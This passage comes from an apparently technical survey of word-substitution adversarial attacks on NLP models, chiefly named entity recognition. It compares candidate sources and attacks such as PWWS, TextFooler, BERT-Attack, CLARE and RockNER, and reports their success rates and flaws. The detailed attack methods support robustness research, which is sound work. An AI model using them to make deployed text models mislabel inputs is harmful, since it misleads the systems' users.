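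A source of candidate words that often fails to preserve meaning may therefore do less harm in NER than in sentiment analysis. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimate that 96% to 99% of the word-substitution attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. That would be a serious fault in a paraphrase, but the figure does not show how many entity labels the same substitutions would have changed, and that share could be far smaller.

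Even replacing a word with its antonym can change the correct label. In "She left Barcelona in May", Barcelona is most naturally the city, but if "joined" replaces "left", it is the football club, and the correct label changes from location to organisation. CoNLL-2003 contains many names with this ambiguity, because it labels a city or country as an organisation when the name stands for a sports team. Agarwal and colleagues found that about 32% of the organisations in its test set occur in lines of sports scores. The harm done by a source of substitutes therefore depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Replacing "free" with "expensive" changes a fact about the rackets, whereas replacing "rackets" with "guidance" changes what Wilson is likely to be.

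In some tasks, such as semantic parsing, a change of meaning also changes the correct output. A semantic parser translates a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning. *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* (2021) therefore tests parsers on altered sentences that keep the original meaning.

### Changing the label on purpose

A study can also change the label deliberately and score the victim against the new one. Reich, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Expert Guided Adversarial Augmentation For Improving Generalization in Named Entity Recognition*, did this with the CoNLL-2003 test set:

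| New type | Original | Altered | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| organisation | graduate in Brazil | graduate from Brazil University | 510 |
| location | Munich Re says | Munich's largest corporation says | 99 |
| person | The Colts won | Colts Zardari and her team won | 391 |

Their program uses lists that experts wrote for each target type. To make an organisation, it adds one of 44 words or phrases, such as "University", to a one-word name. To make a person, it adds one of 152 surnames. To make a location, it deletes words such as "Re" from the name of an organisation, so that a real place remains. It can also add context that suits the new type, such as "and her team". The new label is known in advance because each list belongs to one type. Two graduate students with a background in linguistics then selected 1,000 good-quality sentences and made small corrections.

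With this method, the old label is wrong. A victim that still labels "Brazil" as a location in "Brazil University" has relied on the familiar name and missed the change. BERT's F1 was 90.82 on the ordinary test set and 71.80 on the new sentences. The change of type may not explain the whole difference, because some of the new sentences are odd ("Colts Zardari" is an unlikely name) and the higher figure covers the whole test set rather than the originals of the same 1,000 sentences.

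Reich and colleagues also added altered sentences to the training data, leaving out a quarter of the phrases so that the test would contain some new ones. Altering 10% of the eligible training examples raised F1 on the new sentences to 86.16. Altering all of them raised it to 87.74, or to 92.97 if training included every phrase. BERT had learned something general about changes of type, but part of the gain came from memorising the phrases.

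### Part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing

A part-of-speech tagger labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and a dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Neural Network-based Dependency Parsing Models* (Zheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) showed that parsers have adversarial examples too. The correct output in both tasks describes the sentence's grammar, so a substitution can change it without changing the entity labels. The table below assumes part-of-speech tags that record tense and separate singular from plural.

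| Substitution | Meaning | Entity labels | Part-of-speech tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| rackets → racquets | same | same | same |
| free → expensive | different | same | same |
| offered → offer | nearly the same | same | different |
| rackets → guidance | different | different | different |

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, argue that small changes to the input are very likely to alter the correct output in structured prediction tasks. In their example, an attack replaces "am" with "fires" in "I am a writer". The result is ungrammatical, and even the corrected "I fire a writer" has a different structure from the original. After one such substitution, the attacker no longer knows the correct output and so cannot tell whether the victim model is wrong.

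Their solution is to compare the victim, A, with two other models, B and C, trained for the same task. If B and C agree with each other but not with A, the attack treats their shared answer as correct. The score is

s = −f(A, B) − f(A, C) + f(B, C)

where f has to measure agreement for the formula to work, although Han and colleagues describe it as measuring difference. Suppose f is the share of words on which two models agree. If all three agree on everything, s = −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. If B and C still agree completely but A matches them on only six words in ten, s rises to −0.6 − 0.6 + 1 = −0.2.

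Han and colleagues used this score to train a model that rewrites whole sentences, with added rewards for fluency and similar meaning. They compared it with a simpler attack that replaces single words, and had people check 50 examples. The table gives the share of sentences on which the victim made at least one error, according to the reference models and according to people:

| Task | Attack | Reference models | People |
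|---|---|---|---|
| parsing | word replacement | 67.4% | 64% |
| parsing | rewriting | 89.0% | 72% |
| tagging | word replacement | 71.6% | 16% |
| tagging | rewriting | 89.0% | 52% |

Both the reference-model figures and the human figures show that rewriting is the stronger attack, but they differ widely on the size of the effect in tagging. One reason is that B and C can make the same mistake, which makes a correct victim appear wrong. Even on unaltered sentences, the reference models flagged errors in 40.7% of parses and 45.7% of tagged sentences, and some of these were presumably the reference models' own mistakes. The human figures are not entirely independent of the reference models, because the parsing annotators could see the models' answers.

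The choice of reference models also matters. When Han and colleagues used as references two copies of the same parser, trained from different random starting points, the human-judged success rate of rewriting fell from 72% to 62%.

In NER, if two reference recognisers both labelled "Wilson" as a person, a study would not count the "guidance" case as a success. This check would not help if both recognisers had learned to label "Wilson" as a company regardless of context. The tagging results are a good reason to have people label a sample as well.

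## Synonyms from dictionaries and word vectors

In an attack on NER, a synonym is a safe substitute if it preserves the sentence's meaning, because the labels then stay the same. But most common words have several meanings, and a synonym for one meaning can be nonsense where another is intended. Attacks find synonyms either in dictionaries compiled by people or in vector spaces computed from large amounts of text.

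### WordNet and the senses of "racket"

WordNet is a database that groups English words by meaning, so a word with several meanings belongs to several groups. The noun "racket" belongs to four. The table shows the running example with "rackets" replaced by the other words in each group.

| Sense | Other words in the group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| loud, disturbing noise | none | – |
| unpleasant sound | noise, dissonance | Wilson offered free noises before the tournament in New York. |
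| illegal scheme for profit | fraudulent scheme, illegitimate enterprise | Wilson offered free fraudulent schemes before the tournament in New York. |
| sports implement | racquet | Wilson offered free racquets before the tournament in New York. |

Only "racquets" keeps the meaning. "Noises" removes the word that identified Wilson as a company, and "fraudulent schemes" could make Wilson a swindler. A victim model that labels "Wilson" as a person may therefore be right, as in the "guidance" case. "Racket" is also a verb, and WordNet groups one of its verb senses with "revel" and "make merry", so an attack that ignores parts of speech could produce "Wilson offered free revel".

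An attack can avoid this by identifying a word's sense before looking up its synonyms, but many attacks skip that step. Chen and colleagues assume that a random WordNet synonym keeps the meaning, and they don't describe any check of the word's sense. For "rackets", the chance of drawing "racquet" is one in five, even if the attack draws only from nouns.

Chiang and Lee measured how often attacks on text classifiers replace a word with a synonym for the wrong sense. In a film review that says "I highly recommend it", for example, WordNet's synonym for the right sense of "recommend" is "commend". "Urge" and "advocate" belong to another sense, as in a travel agent recommending that people stay at home. Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news texts from successful attacks by PWWS, which is based on WordNet. Of the 26,600 words PWWS had replaced, about 20% received a synonym for the right sense and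 75% received one for the wrong sense.

The true share of bad substitutions may be somewhat lower than 75%. Chiang and Lee used an automatic tool to determine the sense of each original word, and such tools make mistakes. WordNet's sense distinctions are also very fine. For example, it separates a "loud and disturbing noise" from an unpleasant sound, so replacing "racket" with "noise" could count as a mismatch even where a reader would see no difference. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain most of the mismatches.

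### Word forms and small candidate sets

WordNet stores words in their base form, so a program has to turn "rackets" into "racket" to find the entry, then make the synonym plural. Without the second step, the result is "Wilson offered free racquet". Similarly, the verb "offered" could become "proffer" instead of "proffered". *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) does both conversions, which finds more candidates and avoids some grammatical errors.

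Some entries consist of several words, which matters more in NER than in classification. Replacing "rackets" with "fraudulent schemes" adds a word, so the attack must also add an O label. Otherwise every later label lands one word too early, and the B-LOC that belongs to "New" ends up on "in".

Restricting WordNet to the right sense leaves few candidates. In the running example, it leaves "racquets" for "rackets", "tourney" for "tournament", "proffered" for "offered", and "complimentary", "costless", "gratis" and "gratuitous" for "free". Each word can also stay unchanged, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 40 possible sentences, including the original. With 50 candidates per word, there would be millions. Matching the sense therefore severely limits the search, which gives designers an incentive to ignore sense.

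### PWWS and sememes

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) presents PWWS, an attack designed for text classifiers. For each word, the attack chooses the WordNet synonym that most reduces the victim's probability for the correct class. If the word is a name, the attack also considers a name of the same type that is common in texts of other classes. A context attack on NER would have to leave out this name substitution.

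The attack then decides which word to replace first. It measures the saliency of each word, which is the fall in the correct class's probability when an unknown word takes its place. The priority of word i is

H = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ

where S is the list of saliencies and ΔP is the fall in probability caused by the best synonym. The softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose a text has two replaceable words, with saliencies of 0.30 and 0.05, and their best synonyms lower the probability by 0.10 and 0.20. The weights are 0.56 and 0.44, so the priorities are about 0.056 and 0.088. The second word goes first, although the first has six times the saliency, because the softmax makes small differences between saliencies smaller still.

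PWWS was very effective against the classifiers of its time. On film reviews, it reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network from 86.6% to 5.5% by changing 3.8% of the words. Replacing words with random WordNet synonyms reduced accuracy only to 45.4% and changed 22.0% of the words. Since both methods used the same dictionary, the difference came from the search. On news texts, the network was still 56.7% accurate after PWWS changed 16.8% of the words.

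Ren and colleagues conclude from a human evaluation that the altered texts preserve meaning well and that people hardly notice the changes. Their published examples only partly support this. Changing "nuclear" to "atomic" in a headline about South Korea makes a classifier move the story from science to world news, which is clearly an error. Changing "funny as hell" to "laughable as hell" in a film review turns the predicted sentiment from positive to negative, but this new prediction is easier to defend because calling a film laughable is usually an insult.

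Yang, Liu and colleagues give stranger examples from PWWS in *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*. PWWS changed "marvellous" music to "tall" music, presumably because both words can mean "hard to believe", as in "a tall story". It also changed "How do I become a baseball player?" to "How do I go a baseball actor?", but the classifier still classified the question correctly. So a poor substitution can make a sentence much less natural without making the attack succeed.

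Other errors come from replacing one word of a fixed phrase, as when "high school" becomes "tall school". Yang and colleagues' attack looks up pairs of neighbouring words first, so it can replace "high school" with "secondary school".

Zang and colleagues tried to get more candidates without giving up the precision of a dictionary. They used HowNet, which describes the meanings of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. One word can replace another if they have the same part of speech and a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other. This gives more candidates than WordNet because two words can have the same sememes even if WordNet doesn't list them as synonyms.

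Zang and colleagues argue that their method avoids the unsuitable substitutes that word vectors and language models introduce. However, the rule only requires some sense of each word to match, whether or not the sentence uses that sense, so it has the same weakness as WordNet without sense selection.

Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of a larger candidate set by running the same search with WordNet alone and with WordNet and HowNet together. In both cases, the attack could replace up to 20 words.

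| Texts and victim model | WordNet | WordNet and HowNet |
|---|---|---|
| news, word-based network | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| news, character-based network | 80.7% | 92.2% |
| questions, word-based network | 70.3% | 90.1% |

The figures are the percentage of texts misclassified after the attack. The larger set also reduced the average number of replaced words, from 2.78 to 1.85 for the questions. However, the number of replacements is a weak indicator of how natural the text is. With both dictionaries, one successful attack replaced a single word in the baseball question, producing "How do I become a cubicle player?" Yang and colleagues did not collect human ratings that could show whether the added candidates read better or worse.

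### Antonyms and counter-fitting

Word vectors avoid the shortage of candidates, since every word has as many neighbours as the attacker wants. The vectors are computed from the contexts in which words occur, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. These include antonyms as well as synonyms. For example, "expensive" and "inexpensive" get similar vectors because people write about expensive and inexpensive hotels in almost the same way.

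Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, show the problem in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, and correct it with a method they call counter-fitting. It takes existing vectors and moves them so that known synonyms are closer together and known antonyms further apart. These are some of the nearest neighbours before and after:

| Word | Before | After |
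|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly | costly, pricy, overpriced |
| British | American, Australian, Britain | Brits, London, BBC |

The method minimises the sum of three costs. Let d be the distance between two words in the new space, defined as 1 minus the cosine of their vectors, and let d₀ be their distance in the original space. The costs are

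antonym cost = sum of max(0, 1 − d) over all known antonym pairs

synonym cost = sum of d over all known synonym pairs

preservation cost = sum of max(0, d − d₀) over all pairs of original neighbours

Suppose two antonyms have a cosine similarity of 0.7, and so a distance of 0.3. They add 0.7 to the antonym penalty, and this amount falls to zero once their vectors are at right angles. Two synonyms with a cosine similarity of 0.6 add 0.4 to the synonym penalty, and this amount shrinks as their vectors move closer.

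The preservation penalty prevents these movements from destroying what the original vectors captured about other words. It applies to pairs whose original distance was at most 0.2, and it increases only when they move farther apart. For example, a pair that moves from a distance of 0.10 to 0.25 adds 0.15 to the penalty.

Mrkšić and colleagues weighted the three terms of the objective function equally. The program ran in under two minutes on a laptop. They tested the resulting vectors on SimLex-999, a list of word pairs that people have ranked by similarity of meaning. Counter-fitting raised GloVe's rank correlation with the human ranking from 0.41 to 0.58. The correlation for Paragram vectors, which had already been trained to recognise paraphrases, rose from 0.69 to 0.74, close to the average of 0.78 for individual human raters. Mrkšić's code repository provides the improved Paragram vectors,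 although some later papers call them counter-fitted GloVe.

The correction is incomplete because the vocabulary contains 76,427 words but only 31,828 known synonym pairs, so a word has fewer than one known synonym on average. Most of a word's neighbours therefore still depend on the original vectors. Counter-fitting does help a little, indirectly, with pairs that are not listed. Of eight badly misjudged word pairs that it corrected, five were not among the known synonyms or antonyms.

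Each word also still has only one vector, so the neighbours of "racket" may relate to the noise, the fraud or the sports implement. For NER, a further risk is that a neighbour may belong to a different entity class. "British" has "London" and "BBC" as neighbours, but CoNLL-2003 labels nationalities as miscellaneous, "London" as a location and "BBC" as an organisation, so either substitution would change the correct label. A context attack avoids this labelling error because it does not replace names.

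Chiang and Lee examined the 30 nearest neighbours of words that an attack on news texts had replaced. On average, the lists from counter-fitted vectors contained 0.2 synonyms in the right sense, 1.0 in the wrong sense, 1.6 other forms of the same word and no antonyms, which counter-fitting had evidently removed. The remaining 27 words were in none of these groups. Some of them could still be usable, because WordNet does not list every word that fits a sentence. For example, "paddles" is not a synonym of "rackets", but it preserves the labels.

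Raising the word-similarity threshold does not solve the problem. Chiang and Lee tested how well vector similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other candidates, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.98 against antonyms and at least 0.90 against random words, but only 0.63 against synonyms in the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word it was 0.43, worse than chance, because those forms tend to be closer to the original word than real synonyms. A higher threshold therefore tends to keep "racket" as a substitute for "rackets" and remove better candidates.

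### From TextFooler to entity recognition

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) presents TextFooler, which takes its candidates from the counter-fitted vectors. It attacks text classifiers and models that predict whether one sentence follows from another. Dirkson and colleagues' context attack (the one in the "paddles" example) adapts TextFooler to NER. Its candidates for each word are at most 50 neighbours with the same part of speech, a word similarity of at least 0.5 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.8. If no candidate lowers the score of the correct label, the attack keeps the original word.

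The attack has an extra rule for names of several words. If the target is "New York", it chooses a candidate that makes the victim mislabel only "York" over one that changes neither label. After that, it uses only the score for "New", since "York" is already mislabeled.

For each dataset, Dirkson and colleagues trained three BERT models from different random starting points and averaged the results. Besides CoNLL-2003 and W-NUT 2017, they used two biomedical datasets, NCBI (diseases) and BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals).

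| | CoNLL-2003 | W-NUT 2017 | NCBI | BC5CDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 36.3% | 42.2% | 20.2% | 38.8% |
| Partial success | 51.0% | 51.6% | 29.3% | 45.9% |
| Context words changed | 15.6% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Median sentence similarity | 0.928 | 0.926 | 0.920 | 0.946 |

The success rates are percentages of the names that the victim had labelled correctly before the attack. In just over half the full successes on CoNLL-2003, the victim gave the name a wrong type, and in the rest it missed the name. On W-NUT 2017, it missed the name in 61% of full successes. Changing one word was enough in over 75% of cases. This is compatible with the share of context words changed, because in a sentence with seven words outside its names, one change is 14% of the context.

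The attack also succeeded more often on sentences with more replaceable words, which give it more chances to find a successful substitute. The size of the candidate set therefore probably matters in NER, as it does in text classification.

The partial successes are harder to interpret. A one-word name cannot be partly mislabelled, so a rate of 51.0% means that more than half the attacked names in CoNLL-2003 had several words. That is surprising for news stories, which are full of surnames and single-word names of countries and cities. The count may be based on the pieces into which BERT splits rarer words. The full success rate does not have this problem, so it is safer to compare with other studies.

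### Grammatical and other faults

Dirkson and colleagues had two raters judge the grammar of CoNLL-2003 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means acceptable. The first rater gave the original sentences an average of 3.51 and the attacked ones 3.05. The second gave 4.34 and 3.68. Both differences were statistically significant. The two raters for BC5CDR also gave lower average scores after the attack, 3.86 instead of 4.43 and 4.35 instead of 4.78.

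The size of the loss is uncertain because the raters used the scale differently. On the original CoNLL-2003 sentences, the two raters' averages were 0.83 points apart, which is more than either rater's scores dropped after the attack. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.353. For the biomedical sentences it was 0.177, probably because the raters were linguists and found the subject matter difficult. It is more certain that there was a loss, since all four raters gave the attacked sentences lower scores.

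Dirkson and colleagues found several faults by hand that could be expected from the word vectors. The neighbours of "surfed", as in "surfed the Internet", include "googled" but also "paddled", which fits only the other sense of surfing. Some substitutes are not English, such as "nombre" for "number". In one sentence, "to vie for" a United Nations post became "to existence for", because "vie" is French for "life". Mrkšić and colleagues took their vocabulary from film subtitles, which may be how foreign words entered it.

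The filters should have stopped some of these substitutions. "Vie" is a verb and "existence" is a noun, so the part-of-speech check failed, as it did when "open" became "openness". The sentence-similarity filter also failed, so a median similarity of about 0.93 on CoNLL-2003 does not rule out visible grammatical errors.

### Rare synonyms

Some substitutions in these attacks are correct but unusual. Dirkson and colleagues report that BERT often fails when a rare synonym replaces a common word, such as "salubrious" for "healthy". *Knowledge discovery from patient forums* (Dirkson, 2022), a thesis that includes a revised version of the study, describes the weakness mainly as BERT having trouble when words near a name are replaced with synonyms that were rare in its training data.

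The running example can show how odd such text becomes even when every synonym has the right sense:

> Wilson proffered gratis racquets before the tourney in New York.

The sentence is grammatical, means the same as the original and has the same labels, but hardly anyone would write it. A recogniser that labels "Wilson" as a person here has made a real error. Rare substitutes should be the hardest for the model, but they are also the most likely to make a reader suspect that a computer altered the text. Grammar ratings would miss this problem because "gratis racquets" is grammatical.

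The evidence that rarity itself causes the errors is limited, however. It comes from reading successful examples, and Dirkson and colleagues report no test of whether the successful context words were rarer than the failed ones. They did test this for replaced names, but in a different attack. A common word may have few common synonyms, so most of its 50 neighbours could be rare whether or not they cause errors. "Salubrious" would then appear among the successes because many of the candidates are rare.

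Comparing the word frequency of successful and unsuccessful candidates for the same word would help show whether the attack relies on rare words. A second test could rerun the attack with only candidates about as common as the original word. If the attack rate fell sharply, and fell less when the same number of candidates was removed at random, rarity would explain much of the attack's strength.

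A word can also be rare for the model but ordinary for the reader. SciBERT is a version of BERT trained from scratch on scientific text, with its own vocabulary. Against SciBERT, the attack fully succeeded on 26.4% of names in NCBI and 45.0% in BC5CDR, compared with 20.2% and 38.8% against BERT, and it changed fewer words. Dirkson and colleagues suggest that replacing a scientific word with a more common English one may mislead SciBERT. They did not test this, but if they are right, such a substitution could make the sentence easier to read.

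## Substitutes from masked language models

A masked language model is trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides, so it can propose words for any gap. It chooses candidates based on the context, unlike a dictionary or a vector space.

### How the model fills a gap

Suppose an attack blanks out "rackets" in the running example:

> Wilson offered free ____ before the tournament in New York.

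The model gives a score z to every entry in its vocabulary, which has 30,522 entries in the lower-case version of BERT. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / [exp(z(v₁)) + exp(z(v₂)) + …]

where v₁, v₂ and so on are all the entries in the vocabulary. A word that scores 3 points below another is about 20 times less likely. The candidates and figures in this table are invented:

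| Candidate | Score | Probability | "Wilson" is most naturally |
|---|---|---|---|
| tickets | 9.0 | 0.140 | a company or a person |
| lessons | 8.5 | 0.085 | a person |
| food | 8.0 | 0.052 | a company or a person |
| rackets | 6.0 | 0.007 | a company |
| racquets | 3.0 | 0.0003 | a company |

Every candidate is a noun that can follow "free" without an article, because other words rarely occur in that position in ordinary text. But the calculation does not use the word "rackets", which the attack has removed. The true synonym "racquets" therefore ranks far below "lessons", and substituting "lessons" could change the correct label of "Wilson".

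*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) illustrates the problem with "the food was good", where BERT may well predict "bad" in place of "good". This change matters less in NER because the entity labels would still be correct.

Candidates that are names do more harm, and BERT can produce them. Chiang and Lee print the 30 words that BERT ranked highest for "Private" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". With the word hidden, the list included "google", "facebook", "baltimore" and "donald". In an attack on NER, these could create new names, as "Prince" did in the earlier example. The list also contained fragments such as "hs" and "mv", so BERT's candidates are not always grammatical, at least in headlines.

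### Hiding the word or leaving it visible

BAE masks the word and uses BERT to predict replacements. It takes the top 50 predictions and removes those with a different part of speech or a sentence similarity below 0.8. Chiang and Lee list the threshold as 0.936, probably because they converted it to a different similarity scale (1 − 0.2/π rounds to 0.936). BAE then tests the remaining candidates on the victim model and chooses among them by the same rule as the attack in the "paddles" example.

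In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) leave the original word visible instead of masking it. They argue that if "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well, and nothing leads the model to favor words close to "cat". A visible word influences BERT's prediction at its own position, and the attack takes its candidates from the words BERT ranks highest there. This also takes less computation, since one run of the model provides candidates for every position, while masking requires a separate run for each word. BERT-ATTACK took 16 seconds per film review, compared with 42 for TextFooler.

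Chiang and Lee compared the two designs on words that TextFooler had changed in news texts. The table shows the average number of candidates of each kind in a list of 30:

| Kind of candidate | Word hidden | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| synonym in the right sense | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| synonym in the wrong sense | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| antonym | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| other form of the same word | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| none of these | 28.93 | 27.99 |

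Leaving the word visible almost doubles the number of right-sense synonyms, but only to about one for every seven lists. Counter-fitted vectors did slightly better, with 0.22 per list. The visible word also doubles the number of other forms of the same word, many of which would make the sentence ungrammatical. Chiang and Lee attribute each design to the wrong attack, as the code in TextAttack's *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM* confirms, but this doesn't affect their counts.

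Synonym counts may understate the benefit of leaving the word visible for NER, where a substitute only has to preserve the labels. When "Team" was hidden in the same headline, the candidates included "helicopter", "rocket" and "google". When it was visible, they included "firm", "committee", "crew" and "club", all groups of people, although "weekend" and "button" also appeared. If this pattern is general, leaving the word visible should change the entity type less often, but a single headline is too little evidence to show that.

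Closeness to the original word doesn't guarantee natural wording either. In one of Li, Ma and colleagues' successful attacks, "I highly recommend it" became "I inordinately recommend it", and the victim model's prediction changed from positive to negative. They acknowledge that BERT sometimes produces antonyms or unrelated words. They also expect candidates to be less suitable in very short texts, which give the model little context. This could be a problem for CoNLL-2003, where many names occur in bare lines of sports results.

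### Words split into pieces

BERT splits words that are not in its vocabulary into pieces. An attack can still mask the whole word and have BERT predict one vocabulary entry in its place, but if the word is left visible, BERT makes separate predictions for each piece. BERT-Attack combines these predictions, so a word with t pieces and K predictions per piece has Kᵗ combinations. Chiang and Lee give K as 48, which makes 2,304 combinations for two pieces and 110,592 for three.

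The attack ranks the combinations by perplexity and keeps the best K. Suppose BERT split "rackets" into "rack" and "ets", and the predictions included "pack" and "jack" for the first piece and "ets" and "ages" for the second. With invented probabilities, the ranking would be:

| Combination | Probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| packets | 0.10 and 0.60 | 4.1 |
| jackets | 0.05 and 0.60 | 5.8 |
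| packages | 0.10 and 0.02 | 22.4 |
| jackages | 0.05 and 0.02 | 31.6 |

The ranking places non-words such as "jackages" low on the list but does not exclude them. Including split words made the attack stronger, lowering the victim's post-attack accuracy on restaurant reviews from 7.1% to 5.1%. Average sentence similarity also rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.77, perhaps because the attack could then change the most important words instead of several others.

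TextAttack's version of this step appears to have an error. It sorts the combinations by perplexity but then discards the sorted list and keeps the first combinations it built. For a word of two pieces, these usually all begin with BERT's first choice for the first piece. An attack run through this code could therefore propose "rackages" but never "jackets", so its results for rare words may not reflect BERT-Attack as published.

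### CLARE

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, present CLARE, which also hides words but can change the length of a sentence. It has three operations:

| Operation | Gap | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| replace | free ____ before | free tickets before |
| insert | free ____ rackets | free tennis rackets |
| merge | offered ____ before | offered equipment before |

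Merging replaces two neighbouring words with one, and CLARE does this only within noun phrases. In NER, every merge removes a label. If CLARE merged "New York" into "Seattle", the labels B-LOC, I-LOC would have to become B-LOC.

For each gap, the candidate set is

Z = {z : p(z) > k and sim(x, x′) > ℓ}

where x′ is the sentence with z in the gap, k is the minimum probability and ℓ the minimum similarity. CLARE then picks the candidate that most reduces the victim's probability for the correct class. It finds the best operation at each position and applies these one after another, starting with the most damaging, until the victim makes an error or the attack reaches its limit.

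On news classification, CLARE succeeded on 79.1% of texts with all three operations, 68.1% with insertion alone, 66.7% with replacement alone and 47.2% with merging alone. BERT-Attack succeeded on 63.4%. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that CLARE with replacement alone beats BERT-Attack because its choice of positions takes the substitutes into account, while BERT-Attack ranks positions beforehand. That is plausible, but the two attacks also use different language models, and only CLARE masks the word being replaced.

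### Settings that control the trade-off

When Li, Ma and colleagues increased K, the number of candidates, BERT-Attack succeeded more often and average similarity fell by less than 2%. They conclude that the extra candidates are reasonable. But they measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, whose scores barely change even when the substitutes are random words, so the small drop is weak evidence for their conclusion.

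A minimum probability admits only a few candidates where only a few words fit, whereas a fixed K admits the same number at every position. It also limits the size of the set. Because probabilities add up to 1, at most 200 words can have a probability of at least 0.005, the threshold that Chiang and Lee report for CLARE. On average, 42 words exceed it. TextAttack's default is ten times lower, at 0.0005. When Li, Ma and colleagues added a probability threshold to BERT-Attack, the victim model's accuracy on film reviews rose only from 11.4% to 12.4%, so the least likely candidates had contributed little to the attack.

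The probability threshold mattered far more in CLARE. Li, Zhang and colleagues removed each constraint in turn on the news texts:

| Version | Success rate | Perplexity | Added grammar errors | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full CLARE | 79.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| no minimum similarity | 82.4% | 86.8 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| no minimum probability | 95.7% | 162.8 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Without the minimum similarity, the attack gained about 3 points and perplexity hardly changed. Without the minimum probability, it gained almost 17 points, but perplexity nearly doubled and grammar errors quadrupled. In this last version, the candidates were 200 random vocabulary entries that only had to pass the similarity check. Random words therefore fooled this classifier more often than plausible ones, and the similarity check did not keep the text fluent. Part of the gain may come from having more candidates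 to try.

Filtering for fluency can weaken a synonym attack even more. Li, Zhang and colleagues added a filter to TextFooler that kept only the 20% of candidates with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2. Perplexity on the news texts fell from 331.3 to 144.6, but the success rate also fell, from 56.1% to 23.1%. CLARE with replacement alone did better on both measures, with a success rate of 66.7% and a perplexity of 85.6. Few synonyms from word vectors fit the sentence, so a strict filter leaves few candidates, while a masked language model starts with words that fit. These figures are for text classification, though, not NER.

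### RockNER and the rank window

Most attacks start with the model's most probable words. RockNER, the attack by Lin and colleagues, instead uses predictions ranked from about 100th to 200th, to make the context unlike the training data. For the gap in the running example, the top predictions might include "tickets" and "food", and the lower-ranked ones "haircuts" or "telescopes".

RockNER's window and CLARE's minimum probability tend to select different parts of the list. The word ranked 150th has a probability of at most 1/150, or about 0.0067, and usually much less, because higher-ranked words take most of the total. On average, only 42 words exceed CLARE's minimum, so CLARE would reject most of RockNER's candidates.

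How natural those candidates are depends on the gap. Many things can be free before a tournament, so the 150th-ranked noun may read well. In "She took a deep ____", the best word is "breath" and the 150th is probably nonsense. A rank window accepts the same ranks for both gaps, but adding a low minimum probability would exclude the nonsense words in the second.

RockNER hides up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs in a sentence and fills the gaps from left to right, so each new word can influence the next. It keeps the versions that lower the performance of BLSTM-CRF, a recogniser without a pretrained language model and the weakest in the study. Lin and colleagues altered the OntoNotes test set in this way, changing 15,664 context words in 8,262 sentences, or just under two per sentence, and then ran six recognisers on the result:

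| Victim model | F1, original | F1, altered context | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLSTM-CRF | 84.6 | 77.3 | 7.3 |
| spaCy | 87.3 | 81.8 | 5.5 |
| Stanza | 87.9 | 83.0 | 4.9 |
| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 85.8 | 4.8 |
| Flair | 90.7 | 86.1 | 4.6 |
| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 87.2 | 5.2 |

BLSTM-CRF loses the most, partly because RockNER selected the sentences for their effect on it. BERT-CRF and RoBERTa-CRF, which use pretrained language models, lose about 5 points, far less than when RockNER replaces the names. Three ways of adding altered training examples did not help RoBERTa-CRF with the new contexts. Its F1 was between 85.7 and 86.9 with the added examples, compared with 87.2 without them. None of the three methods replaced individual context words.

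RockNER never queries the stronger victim models, so a loss of 5 points is probably smaller than a direct attack with the same candidates could cause. In classification, Li, Ma and colleagues found that BERT was still 83% accurate on film reviews altered to fool an LSTM, an older type of neural network, but only 11.4% accurate when BERT-Attack targeted it directly.

The loss may also include cases where the victim model labels a name correctly for the altered sentence but is marked wrong. Lin and colleagues describe the altered contexts as human-readable but report no human check of them, and the examples in their appendix are all entity attacks. They also do not describe a rule that excludes names as candidate substitutes. If the altered contexts had changed the type of 1% of the names in the test set and the victim had labelled them all correctly, F1 would fall by about 1 point, a fifth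 of the reported loss.

BERT-CRF's precision fell from 91.9 to 86.7 and its recall from 89.3 to 84.9. The model therefore found about 97 names for every 100 in the original text and about 98 for every 100 in the altered text, but more of the names it found were wrong. These errors could be names with the wrong type or boundaries, ordinary words mistaken for names, or real names that BERT had inserted.

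### When the victim and the source share a model

Many attacks use BERT to generate candidate substitutes, and the victim model is often built on BERT too. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that this weakens the attack. The victim starts its task training with the same parameters as the model that generates the candidates, so a word to which BERT assigns a high probability in a gap may change the victim's internal representation of the sentence very little.

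Their own results fit this explanation. Averaging over their seven classification datasets gives the following accuracies after each attack, where lower figures mean a stronger attack:

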